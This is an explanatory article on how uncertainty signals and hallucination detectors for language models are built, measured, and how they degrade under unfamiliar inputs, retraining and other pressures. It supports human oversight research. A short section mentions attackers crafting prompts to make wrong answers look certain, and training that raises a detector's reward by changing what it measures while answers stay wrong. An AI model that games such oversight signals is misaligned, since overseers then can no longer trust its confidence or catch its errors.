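# How AI uncertainty signals degrade under unfamiliar inputs, adversarial prompts and further training

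## What is an uncertainty signal, and how can it return control to a person?

An uncertainty signal is a number, produced by an AI model or read from its internal workings, that estimates how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether it is wrong. A hospital or a software team can use the signal to let the model handle the cases where it is probably right and pass the others to a person. A handover rule passes a task to a person when the signal crosses a set threshold.

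Uncertainty signals predate language models. Statisticians were scoring probability forecasts in 1950, and by 1970 they had worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Language models have widened the choice of signals. An engineer can use the probability the model assigns to its own words, a confidence figure it outputs on request, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or activity inside the network. Each signal measures something that tended to accompany correct answers on the material where someone checked, not correctness itself. A rule for handing control to a person relies on that link still holding on other material, and perhaps in a retrained model.

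### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text a few letters long. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. The simplest signal collects the probabilities of the tokens it picked. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply them: an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.36. The trouble with the product is that it shrinks with length. A hundred tokens at 0.98 each come out at 0.13, although no single step was in much doubt. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore average over the n tokens before converting back to a probability:

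confidence = exp[ (1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ) ], and uncertainty = 1 − confidence

The short answer now scores 0.71 and the long one 0.98.

Even after averaging, these are probabilities of particular wordings rather than of their shared meaning. A model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence, and so look unsure of a fact on which all its answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) distinguishes true/false and multiple-choice questions, where one token carries the whole reply and its probability can serve as a measure of confidence, from long free answers, which need a measure of confidence in their meaning.

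*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by turning open questions into true-or-false ones. The model first answers the question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The signal, P(True), is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, the signal was poor, with values mostly near 50%. Worked examples brought the values closer to the real success rate. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

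### Verbalized confidence

Another way to get an uncertainty signal is to ask the model how confident it is. This method, called verbalized confidence, needs only the model's text and adds almost no overhead, which is why *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the common choices for systems built on models accessed through an API. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. Each of its 200 multiple-choice questions ends by asking for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess. A reply that the scoring program cannot parse counts as a guess at 25%, because leaving it out would inflate the scores of models that refuse hard questions. Among the fifteen models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and its answers were more often right when it gave higher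 probabilities. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a probability either near 25 or above 80.

A model can also express confidence through its wording. Tao and colleagues had a second model score hedges such as "probably" and "might" in the answers of 80 models to a hard exam-style test. These scores were a better uncertainty signal than either the stated numbers or the token probabilities. Part of that advantage came from the smallest models, which often ignored the instructions. The scoring model marked their muddled replies as uncertain, and many of those replies were wrong, so for these models the score was partly detecting bad formatting.

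A stated confidence figure can be accurate on average over a thousand questions without reflecting the computation behind any one answer. Lin and colleagues point to experiments in which a model's written explanation left out the feature of the prompt that had swayed the answer, and a model produces its confidence figure through the same writing process.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, an engineer can put the same question to it several times and compare the answers. The crudest version takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a finer one that works on meanings. They draw ten answers to a question. A language model then checks the answers in pairs, and two answers go into one group if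 each implies the other. Finally they compute the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The full method averages token probabilities to adjust for length, then adds them up within each group. The researchers admit that the averaging has "little theoretical justification". A simpler variant counts answers instead, so it needs only the model's text, and it performs about as well.

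Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The three terms are 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, which sum to about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The total would be 1 × ln 1 = 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 2.30, the maximum, if each had a different one.

The score is zero whenever all ten answers agree, whether they are right or wrong. A model that repeats a common misconception ten times therefore gets the best possible score. The method can also raise false alarms, as it did on a question about the launch of a television service, when the grouping step put answers of "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups.

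Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over raw wordings. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only that semantic entropy catches confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They explicitly excluded errors that a model makes consistently.

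Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect of that exclusion. They collected wrong answers that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in all of fifteen further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Part of this gap is expected because they selected the errors for their consistency. More worryingly, AUROC also fell for signals that don't compare samples, including P(True), which dropped by 0.09 to 0.15. In larger models, varying errors were much rarer, while consistent errors were as common or slightly more common. Checking whether answers agree therefore misses a larger share of a bigger model's remaining mistakes.

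Uncertainty signals can also miss false claims in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first invented claim in a passage with the invented claims that came straight after it. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a passage contains a false statement, the model continues from it, and the continuation is easy to predict even when it is just as false. The models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

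### Probes on internal activations

A probe skips the model's output and reads the numbers that the network computes on the way there, its activations. Building one takes a set of questions with known answers. The model answers them, and the researcher marks each answer right or wrong and saves the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token. Then comes an ordinary statistical fit:

score = σ(w · h + b)

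The fitting procedure learns only the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b to match the scores to the marks as closely as possible, penalizing confident errors heavily. In use, the probe computes one weighted sum per answer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses one probe that reads the state after the last token and another that reads it directly after the question, before the model has written any of its answer.

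The second kind goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, whose version, P(IK), is the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the network, with an extra output added, to predict the share that would be right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reviews later designs, which pool many layers or add attention patterns and token probabilities.

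*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single pass, which avoids repeated sampling. This probe presumably also misses consistent errors, since ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy in its training data. Probes trained on right-or-wrong labels do better on consistent errors, but Tan and colleagues still saw their scores drop from 0.86–0.96 on varying errors to 0.75–0.86 on consistent ones. Adding a probe on a different model's activations recovered part of the loss, probably because different models rarely repeat the same mistake. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong.

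The choice of signal often depends on how much access a company has to the model. A company that rents a model over the internet receives text and sometimes token probabilities, but normally not activations. It can ask the model for a confidence figure, or pay for ten answers instead of one and compare them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Any uncertainty signal can be judged on two largely independent qualities, calibration and discrimination. A signal is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well when wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the actual numbers are. A model that reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person find the wrong answers. A model that reports 99% on every right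 answer and 98% on every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but if half its answers are wrong, it is badly calibrated.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

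Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Its confidence is 90% on 60 of them, and 45 of those (75%) are right. Its confidence is 60% on the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident on the first group and slightly underconfident on the second. The ECE doesn't show this difference because it uses only the size of each gap.

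ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into each of ten groups, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues divided the confidence scale into ten equal intervals. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best, so ECE figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

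Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real estimate. The 100 answers above score 0.218. Discrimination enters the Brier score along with calibration, and so does the plain difficulty of the questions. AUROC measures discrimination alone:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

For the 100 answers, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one is 0.56, barely better than a coin flip. A model that reported 71%, the overall accuracy, for every answer would have an ECE of 0 and a better Brier score, 0.206, but would be useless for picking out errors.

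Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. With labelled examples that resemble the cases the system handles, an engineer can fit a correction that lowers an inflated 90% confidence to an accurate 75%. A correction that only stretches or squeezes the scale keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor ranking.

Tao and colleagues found that, in real models too, good calibration did not reliably bring good error ranking. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress the related finding that their most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence because the two models' Brier scores are both 0.103 to three decimals. Their better evidence is that five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always says so.

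### The parts of a handover rule

A handover rule consists of a signal, a threshold, and a person who takes over when the signal crosses the threshold. It can fail in two ways. A missed failure is a wrong answer that is not handed over because the signal did not cross the threshold. A needless handover sends a person an answer that was right.

With a threshold of 80%, the model keeps 60 of the 100 answers above, including 15 wrong ones, which are the missed failures. The person receives the other 40, including 26 correct answers that didn't need review. Accuracy on the answers the model keeps is 75%. Handing over 40 random answers would have left that accuracy at about 71%, so the signal added about four percentage points. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and a weaker signal makes this tradeoff worse at every threshold.

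The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a handover. Lin and colleagues restate a rule that Chow published in 1970. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a handover a penalty of λ, the system should answer when its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ, and hand over otherwise. If the penalty for a handover is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 80%. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. In the example, the answers marked 90% were right 75% of the time, so all of them should have gone to the person, but the model kept them because its overconfident scores were above the threshold.

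Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to every handover. Later work on "learning to defer" also accounts for the person's mistakes. The model hands over a case when its expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. If the person errs 10% of the time and the penalty equals a 5% chance of error, the model hands over when its own chance of error exceeds 15%. If the cases that are hard for the model are just as hard for the person, who errs on 40% of them, that threshold rises to 45%. The case the model is least certain about is therefore not always the one to hand over.

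People also have more time for handovers at some moments than at others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats human experts as a service with limited capacity, so a needless handover does more harm when the queue is long. In its setting, the system learns how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but it receives human feedback only on the cases it hands over. This makes a decaying signal harder to notice, because no person reviews the failures it misses.

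A model can also hand control to another model instead of a person. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model passes its task to a stronger one, and can do so halfway through an answer that is going badly. Handing over a task is different from declining to answer. In *READY or Not* (2026), "indeterminate" can be the correct result of a medical review, and whether a person should check that result is a separate decision.

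### Four pressures on the signal

People set a threshold using a particular dataset and model version. The signal can weaken afterwards for several reasons, which need different remedies.

Unfamiliar input is one thing that can degrade an uncertainty signal. The questions people ask may differ from those used to fit the probe or check the calibration, which researchers call distribution shift. Even when nobody intends harm, the link between signal and error may not carry over to the new questions. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that detectors of invented content performed close to chance on data unlike the data they were built on.

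With hostile input, an attacker words a prompt or tampers with the model to make a wrong answer look certain or a right one look doubtful. Good average performance on ordinary questions is then weak evidence that the uncertainty signal is reliable, because the attacker looks for cases where it fails.

The model itself can also change during post-training, when developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to be helpful or to solve problems. Its confidence may shift as a side effect. Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with RLVR, reinforcement learning that rewards an answer when an automatic check finds it correct. The reward did not depend on confidence, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became more overconfident.

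The last pressure arises when developers make the signal part of the training reward. Some do this to improve the signal, for instance by subtracting a Brier penalty so that a model loses points for being confident and wrong. Others might reward a model whenever a detector finds nothing suspicious in its output. Training can raise this reward by improving the answers, or by changing what the detector measures while the answers stay as wrong as before. The detector's score is the same in both cases.

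## How far does calibration fall on unfamiliar inputs?

A correction for overconfidence is based on how often the model was right at each confidence level on a set of labelled examples. On other material, the same confidence may go with a much lower success rate. A corrected model often has an expected calibration error (ECE) of a few hundredths on familiar data, but researchers have measured 0.3 to 0.4 under heavy distribution shift, even after correction.

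### Why an old correction fails on new data

The most common correction is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score zₖ for each possible answer k and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by a single number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The engineer chooses the T that minimizes the average of −ln p(correct answer) on labelled examples that the model did not train on.

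Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions but gets only 900 right. A confidence of 97% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.48 between the two scores, and 90% to a gap of ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. The best temperature is therefore 3.48 / 2.20 = 1.58, which lowers the reported confidence to 90%. This matches the model's accuracy, so its ECE on these questions is 0.

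Users then send 1,000 questions of another kind. The score gap is again 3.48 and the corrected confidence is again 90%, but only 650 answers are right, so the ECE is now 0.25. Under a handover rule with a threshold of 80%, the model keeps all 1,000 answers, including 350 wrong ones where the engineer expected 100. A temperature of 5.6 would have given the correct confidence of 65%, but the engineer would need labels from the new questions to find it. At that temperature, the model would also report 65% confidence on the old questions, even though 90% of its answers to them are right.

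More elaborate corrections that use only the score have the same limit. They estimate P(right | score) on the old data, and that probability can be different on the new data. The model would stay calibrated if its raw scores dropped by the right amount on harder material, but in experiments they usually drop too little.

### Image classifiers under corruption

The finding that calibration falls on unfamiliar inputs goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared correction methods on images, news text and advertising clicks. The researchers tuned every method on clean data and then tested it on altered data. For the larger image collections, they used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and mildly distorted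 images, but the error rose sharply under stronger distortion. It still did better than no correction on those images. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced some feature values with random ones, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

Those networks were small by current standards. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated the test with 16 image encoders, networks that convert a satellite picture into a list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder, fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, and then added synthetic clouds at five levels of severity. Average accuracy across four datasets fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third cloud level. At that level, temperature scaling did not reduce average ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and from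 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on everyday photographs.

The clouds also damaged discrimination, which no rescaling could have repaired. Lehmann and colleagues removed the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, as a handover rule would, and measured the accuracy of the rest. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the clouds thickened, partly because there was less room for improvement. At the heaviest level, where accuracy is 0.15, even a perfect signal could raise it only to 0.15 / 0.90 = 0.17. Stronger evidence comes from a measure of how far the confidence ranking falls short of an ideal one across all cutoffs, which rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third cloud level.

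Under corruption, the internal representations of the satellite-trained encoders changed less than those of the other encoders, although they lost just as much useful information. The researchers suggest that this explains the overconfidence, because a classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much when the representation it receives hardly changes. The evidence is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its representation changed little. The clouds were also artificial, and the researchers did not retrain the encoders.

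Correcting a model's calibration on clean images can also make it worse on corrupted ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and on 95 corrupted versions of it. The three newer models were underconfident on clean photographs, and temperature scaling corrected this well, cutting the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the underconfidence of an uncorrected model. Suppose a model's confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 90%, and a correction raises its confidence to 90%. If corruption then cuts accuracy to 75% without changing confidence, the uncorrected model is off by 5 points and the corrected one by 15.

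EVA, another of the newer models, behaved this way. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 respectively, and the three other corrections tested were also worse than no correction. The harm depends on a model's initial calibration. Two older models, ResNet and ViT, still benefited from correction on two sets of naturally shifted photographs.

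### Language models across languages and subjects

With language models, researchers usually fit the correction on one set of questions and apply it to another. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, did this with BASC, a method that needs no labels. It takes two answers to each calibration question and records whether they agree. It then fits a rising step function from the model's confidence score to the share of pairs that agree, and uses that share as the corrected confidence. Once the function is fitted, the model needs to write only one answer to each new question.

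One version of BASC starts from token probabilities, and another first trains a probe on the model's activations to predict agreement. The researchers tested up to nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two mathematics sets and three question-answering sets. The table gives the average ECE when the calibration questions came from the same set as the test questions and when they came from another set on the same subject.

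| Test questions | Calibration questions | Raw token probability | BASC on token probability | BASC with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Same set | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Mathematics | Other set | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | Same set | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Question answering | Other set | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

When the mathematics question set changed, the token-probability version's error tripled, making it worse than the raw probabilities it was meant to improve. The probe version was barely better than the raw probabilities. In question answering, both versions kept part of their advantage. They did best across languages. For example, when the researchers calibrated on Romance languages and tested on the others, the ECE was 0.081 for the token-probability version and 0.076 for the probe version, against 0.135 for raw token probabilities.

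BASC comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it does not cover these cases. Zollo and colleagues split the error at a given confidence into two parts:

error about correctness ≤ error about agreement + gap between agreement and correctness

The proof shows that the error about agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of calibration questions grows. It assumes that the calibration and test questions come from the same source, as does the basic form of conformal prediction, another method with statistical guarantees. This assumption fails when the test questions come from a different source. Even on familiar questions, the proof puts no limit on the gap between agreement and correctness.

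In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train the model itself to state better confidence figures. The model writes one figure before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. Reinforcement learning rewards the first figure for matching the model's success rate across its attempts at that question. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 75%. The target for the second figure is 100% if that answer is right and 0% if it is wrong.

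All 30,000 training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers. The researchers tested the later figure on new mathematics problems and three other sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts). "Before" in the table refers to a model that had learned only the answer format.

| Test | Model size | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC after |
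|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

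Training on mathematics reduced the ECE on every other subject, so some of what the models learned carried over. It carried over least to SimpleQA, where the trained models answered about one question in twenty correctly. Judging by the ECE, their average confidence there was roughly 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. The mathematics figures also slightly overstate how well calibrated the models are, because the researchers used the same mathematics test to choose which version of each model to keep.

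On GPQA, the smaller model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.585), so a handover rule based on it would pick cases for review almost at random. ECE doesn't measure this separation, so the model's ECE of 0.093 looks acceptable despite the failure.

### Frontier models on very hard questions

The leading models of 2026 face much harder tests than these. Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, introduced Humanity's Last Exam because models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests. It has 2,500 questions, mostly from professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Models give an answer and a confidence figure. The calibration error on its leaderboard is not ECE but a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight:

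RMS error = √[ Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² ]

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the ECE is 0.11 and the RMS error is 0.12. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups.

In August 2025 the top model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 25.3% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 50 points. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5. By February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 45.9%, also with a calibration error of 50, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.4% with an error of 46, although on ConfidenceBench it was right more often when it gave higher probabilities. After the leaderboard was updated in September 2026 (Scale Labs, *Humanity's Last Exam*), the top model scored 54.8% with a calibration error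 of 39.

Accuracy rose by more than 29 points from GPT-5, the leader in August 2025, to the leader in September 2026, but calibration error fell by only 11 points. If the newer model had stated the same confidence as GPT-5, its calibration error should have fallen much further, so it is presumably more confident as well as more accurate.

Overconfidence adds less to calibration error on ordinary questions, where a model is usually right. A model that claims 100% confidence in every answer and is right 92% of the time has an ECE of only 0.08. If it still claims 100% but is right only 25% of the time, its ECE is 0.75. Zollo and colleagues found that, across 36 combinations of model and question set, the ECE of token probabilities and of verbalized confidence rose substantially as accuracy fell, while that of BASC stayed fairly stable. A good calibration score on an easy test is therefore weak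 evidence that a model lowers its confidence when it should.

The figures from Humanity's Last Exam probably overstate the problem, though. The organizers accepted an exact-answer question only if several leading models had failed it. This selection makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, and the exam keeps only the questions it got wrong, it will show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. This inflates the early models' calibration errors, which were above 80 points. It should affect later models less, since they weren't used in the selection, but they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

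Errors in the answer key also raise measured overconfidence, because a confident right answer that the key marks wrong counts as overconfident. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this finding. Recent gains may not carry over to other hard questions, since developers optimize their models for leaderboards, as noted in the University of Sydney article.

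### Do ensembles, larger models or calibration training hold up?

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained models. Networks that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which makes the average less confident. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten copies of each network from different random starting points. These ensembles had the lowest ECE under strong image distortion and did best on most other tests, though their calibration still got worse as the distortion grew. Five copies gave most of the benefit.

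Lehmann and colleagues found much less benefit from ensembles. For one encoder, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.009 at the lightest cloud level and by 0.026 at the third, but raised it by 0.027 at the heaviest. The five simple classifiers in each ensemble shared one encoder, so they all lost the same information when clouds covered the image. This probably explains much of the difference from the earlier result. They also tested a Gaussian-process classifier, a statistical model with uncertainty built in, which roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

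Training several large language models to average their outputs would be very expensive. Drawing many answers from one model is a similar approach that takes less compute. Zollo and colleagues used the share of 100 further answers that agreed with the first as the confidence. The ECE was about 0.04 in mathematics and 0.14 in question answering. Both figures are lower than those of BASC with transferred calibration data, because this signal has no fitted part that can become outdated. However, it requires 100 extra answers per question and, like other agreement checks, misses errors that a model repeats.

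Model size has a less consistent effect. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their image networks to test whether ensembles had done better only because they had more capacity. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to strong distortion. In the *CALIBER* results, the 30B model had a lower ECE than the 7B model on GPQA but a higher one on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The two models also have different architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Accuracy evidently doesn't determine calibration on hard questions either. On the September 2026 leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, the models in second and third place had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51.

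Newer training methods may help in some settings. Hekler and colleagues tested image models on mildly shifted photographs without correcting the models' calibration. Expected calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. But when the researchers adapted the newer designs to pictures of skin lesions and corrupted the pictures, calibration error again rose along with classification error. They attribute the newer models' robustness on photographs to extensive training on similar images, which a hospital with a few thousand images of its own cannot reproduce.

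Calibration training has the best record of the three, and its gains still shrink under shift. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that models are best calibrated early in training and then become overconfident while accuracy hardly improves. Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalizes the final model for moving away from it:

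loss = ordinary loss + α × (distance from the early model's probabilities) + β × (distance from probabilities based on its internal features)

They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets. The last column of the table shows EUA-Cal after fine-tuning and testing on the same set, where they ran that comparison.

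| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Easy | EUA-Cal on ARC-Easy | EUA-Cal on the test's own set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.183 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.254 | 0.125 | not tested |

EUA-Cal cut the ECE by about half or more on all three unfamiliar sets, but it also lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two points. The remaining ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA was still five to eight times as large as on ARC-Easy.

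The ARC-Challenge results also help separate the effect of unfamiliar questions from that of difficult ones. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.172 even when the model was trained on ARC-Challenge, so unfamiliarity explains little of the 0.183 in the table. With EUA-Cal, the ECE was 0.036 after training on ARC-Challenge and 0.093 after training on ARC-Easy, so most of the remaining error came from the change of material. Calibration training reduced overconfidence on hard questions, but much of that improvement depended on having seen questions of the same kind.

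The method that is best calibrated on familiar data may not be the best calibrated on unfamiliar data. Finlay and colleagues trained a second version of their models with the two targets swapped, so that the figure given before reasoning had to match a single outcome and the figure given afterward had to match the success rate over all attempts. At 7B, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than the original on mathematics, the familiar data (0.024 against 0.028), but a much higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). It was also worse calibrated on GPQA and TriviaQA.

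## Do hallucination detectors work on material they were not built on?

A hallucination detector flags model output that is probably invented or unsupported. Many detectors are probes, which fit thousands of weights to labelled examples. They can therefore go wrong on new material in more ways than temperature scaling, which fits a single number. In tests, detectors lost little accuracy when researchers changed the instructions in the prompt or the model that wrote the text, but many did little better than guessing when the task or the dataset changed.

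### High scores from recognizing the task

Dubanowska and colleagues examined ReDeEP, the leading detector on the RAGTruth dataset. RAGTruth contains 17,790 answers from six language models, each based on a text or record in the prompt. Human annotators marked any parts that the source did not support. The models answered everyday questions, summarized news, and did "data-to-text" writing, in which they described a business from a record of its address, ratings and amenities. The records are in JSON, a format of brackets and labels that programs use to exchange data.

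ReDeEP is based on the assumption that a model hallucinates when it relies on what it learned in training instead of on the text it was given. The detector therefore combines measurements of how much the model attends to the supplied text and how strongly its feed-forward layers, which hold much of its learned knowledge, change the prediction. On answers from Llama-2 7B, the two versions of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75.

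Dubanowska and colleagues compared these scores with a rule that flags every data-to-text answer, regardless of its content, and no other answers. The rule's AUROC was 0.71. On the larger Llama-2 13B, the rule scored 0.81 and both versions of ReDeEP scored 0.82.

The rule does well because the hallucination rate differs so much between tasks. The published scores imply a test set of 150 Llama-2 7B answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the question answers and 51 of the summaries. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and 27 of the 224 sound ones (12%). For a yes-or-no signal, those two shares determine the AUROC:

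AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) = ½ × (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) ≈ 0.71

ReDeEP scored 0.73 overall, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, which is worse than guessing. The overall score can exceed all three because it also counts pairs of wrong and right answers from different tasks, which make up about 73% of the pairs in this test set. ReDeEP ranks about 55% of within-task pairs correctly, so to reach 0.73 overall it must rank about 80% of cross-task pairs correctly. The task-only rule ranks 79% of them correctly. Nearly all of ReDeEP's apparent skill on this model could therefore come from telling the tasks apart.

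It did somewhat better within individual tasks on Llama-2 13B, scoring 0.67 on business descriptions and 0.65 on question answering. But the pooled score of 0.82 still overstates how well it finds bad answers within one task, which is what a company using a model only for summaries would need it to do.

A detector that reads activations can easily pick up the same shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize the JSON task from Llama-2 7B's last-layer activations, and it made no ranking errors (AUROC 1.0). A probe trained on all of RAGTruth can therefore lower its training error by detecting brackets and labels. Such a probe would make a handover rule unreliable and would mislead a developer who used its score as a training reward.

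### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

The shortcut is useless on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short Wikipedia passages, because every item has the same format. Dubanowska and colleagues had Llama-2 7B answer SQuAD questions, used a larger model to judge its answers against the reference answers, and then tested several detectors. The random forest in the table combines many decision trees. The sparse-autoencoder classifier uses features that a second network extracts from the activations.

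| Detector | AUROC on SQuAD, built on SQuAD | AUROC on SQuAD, built on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.67 | 0.48 |
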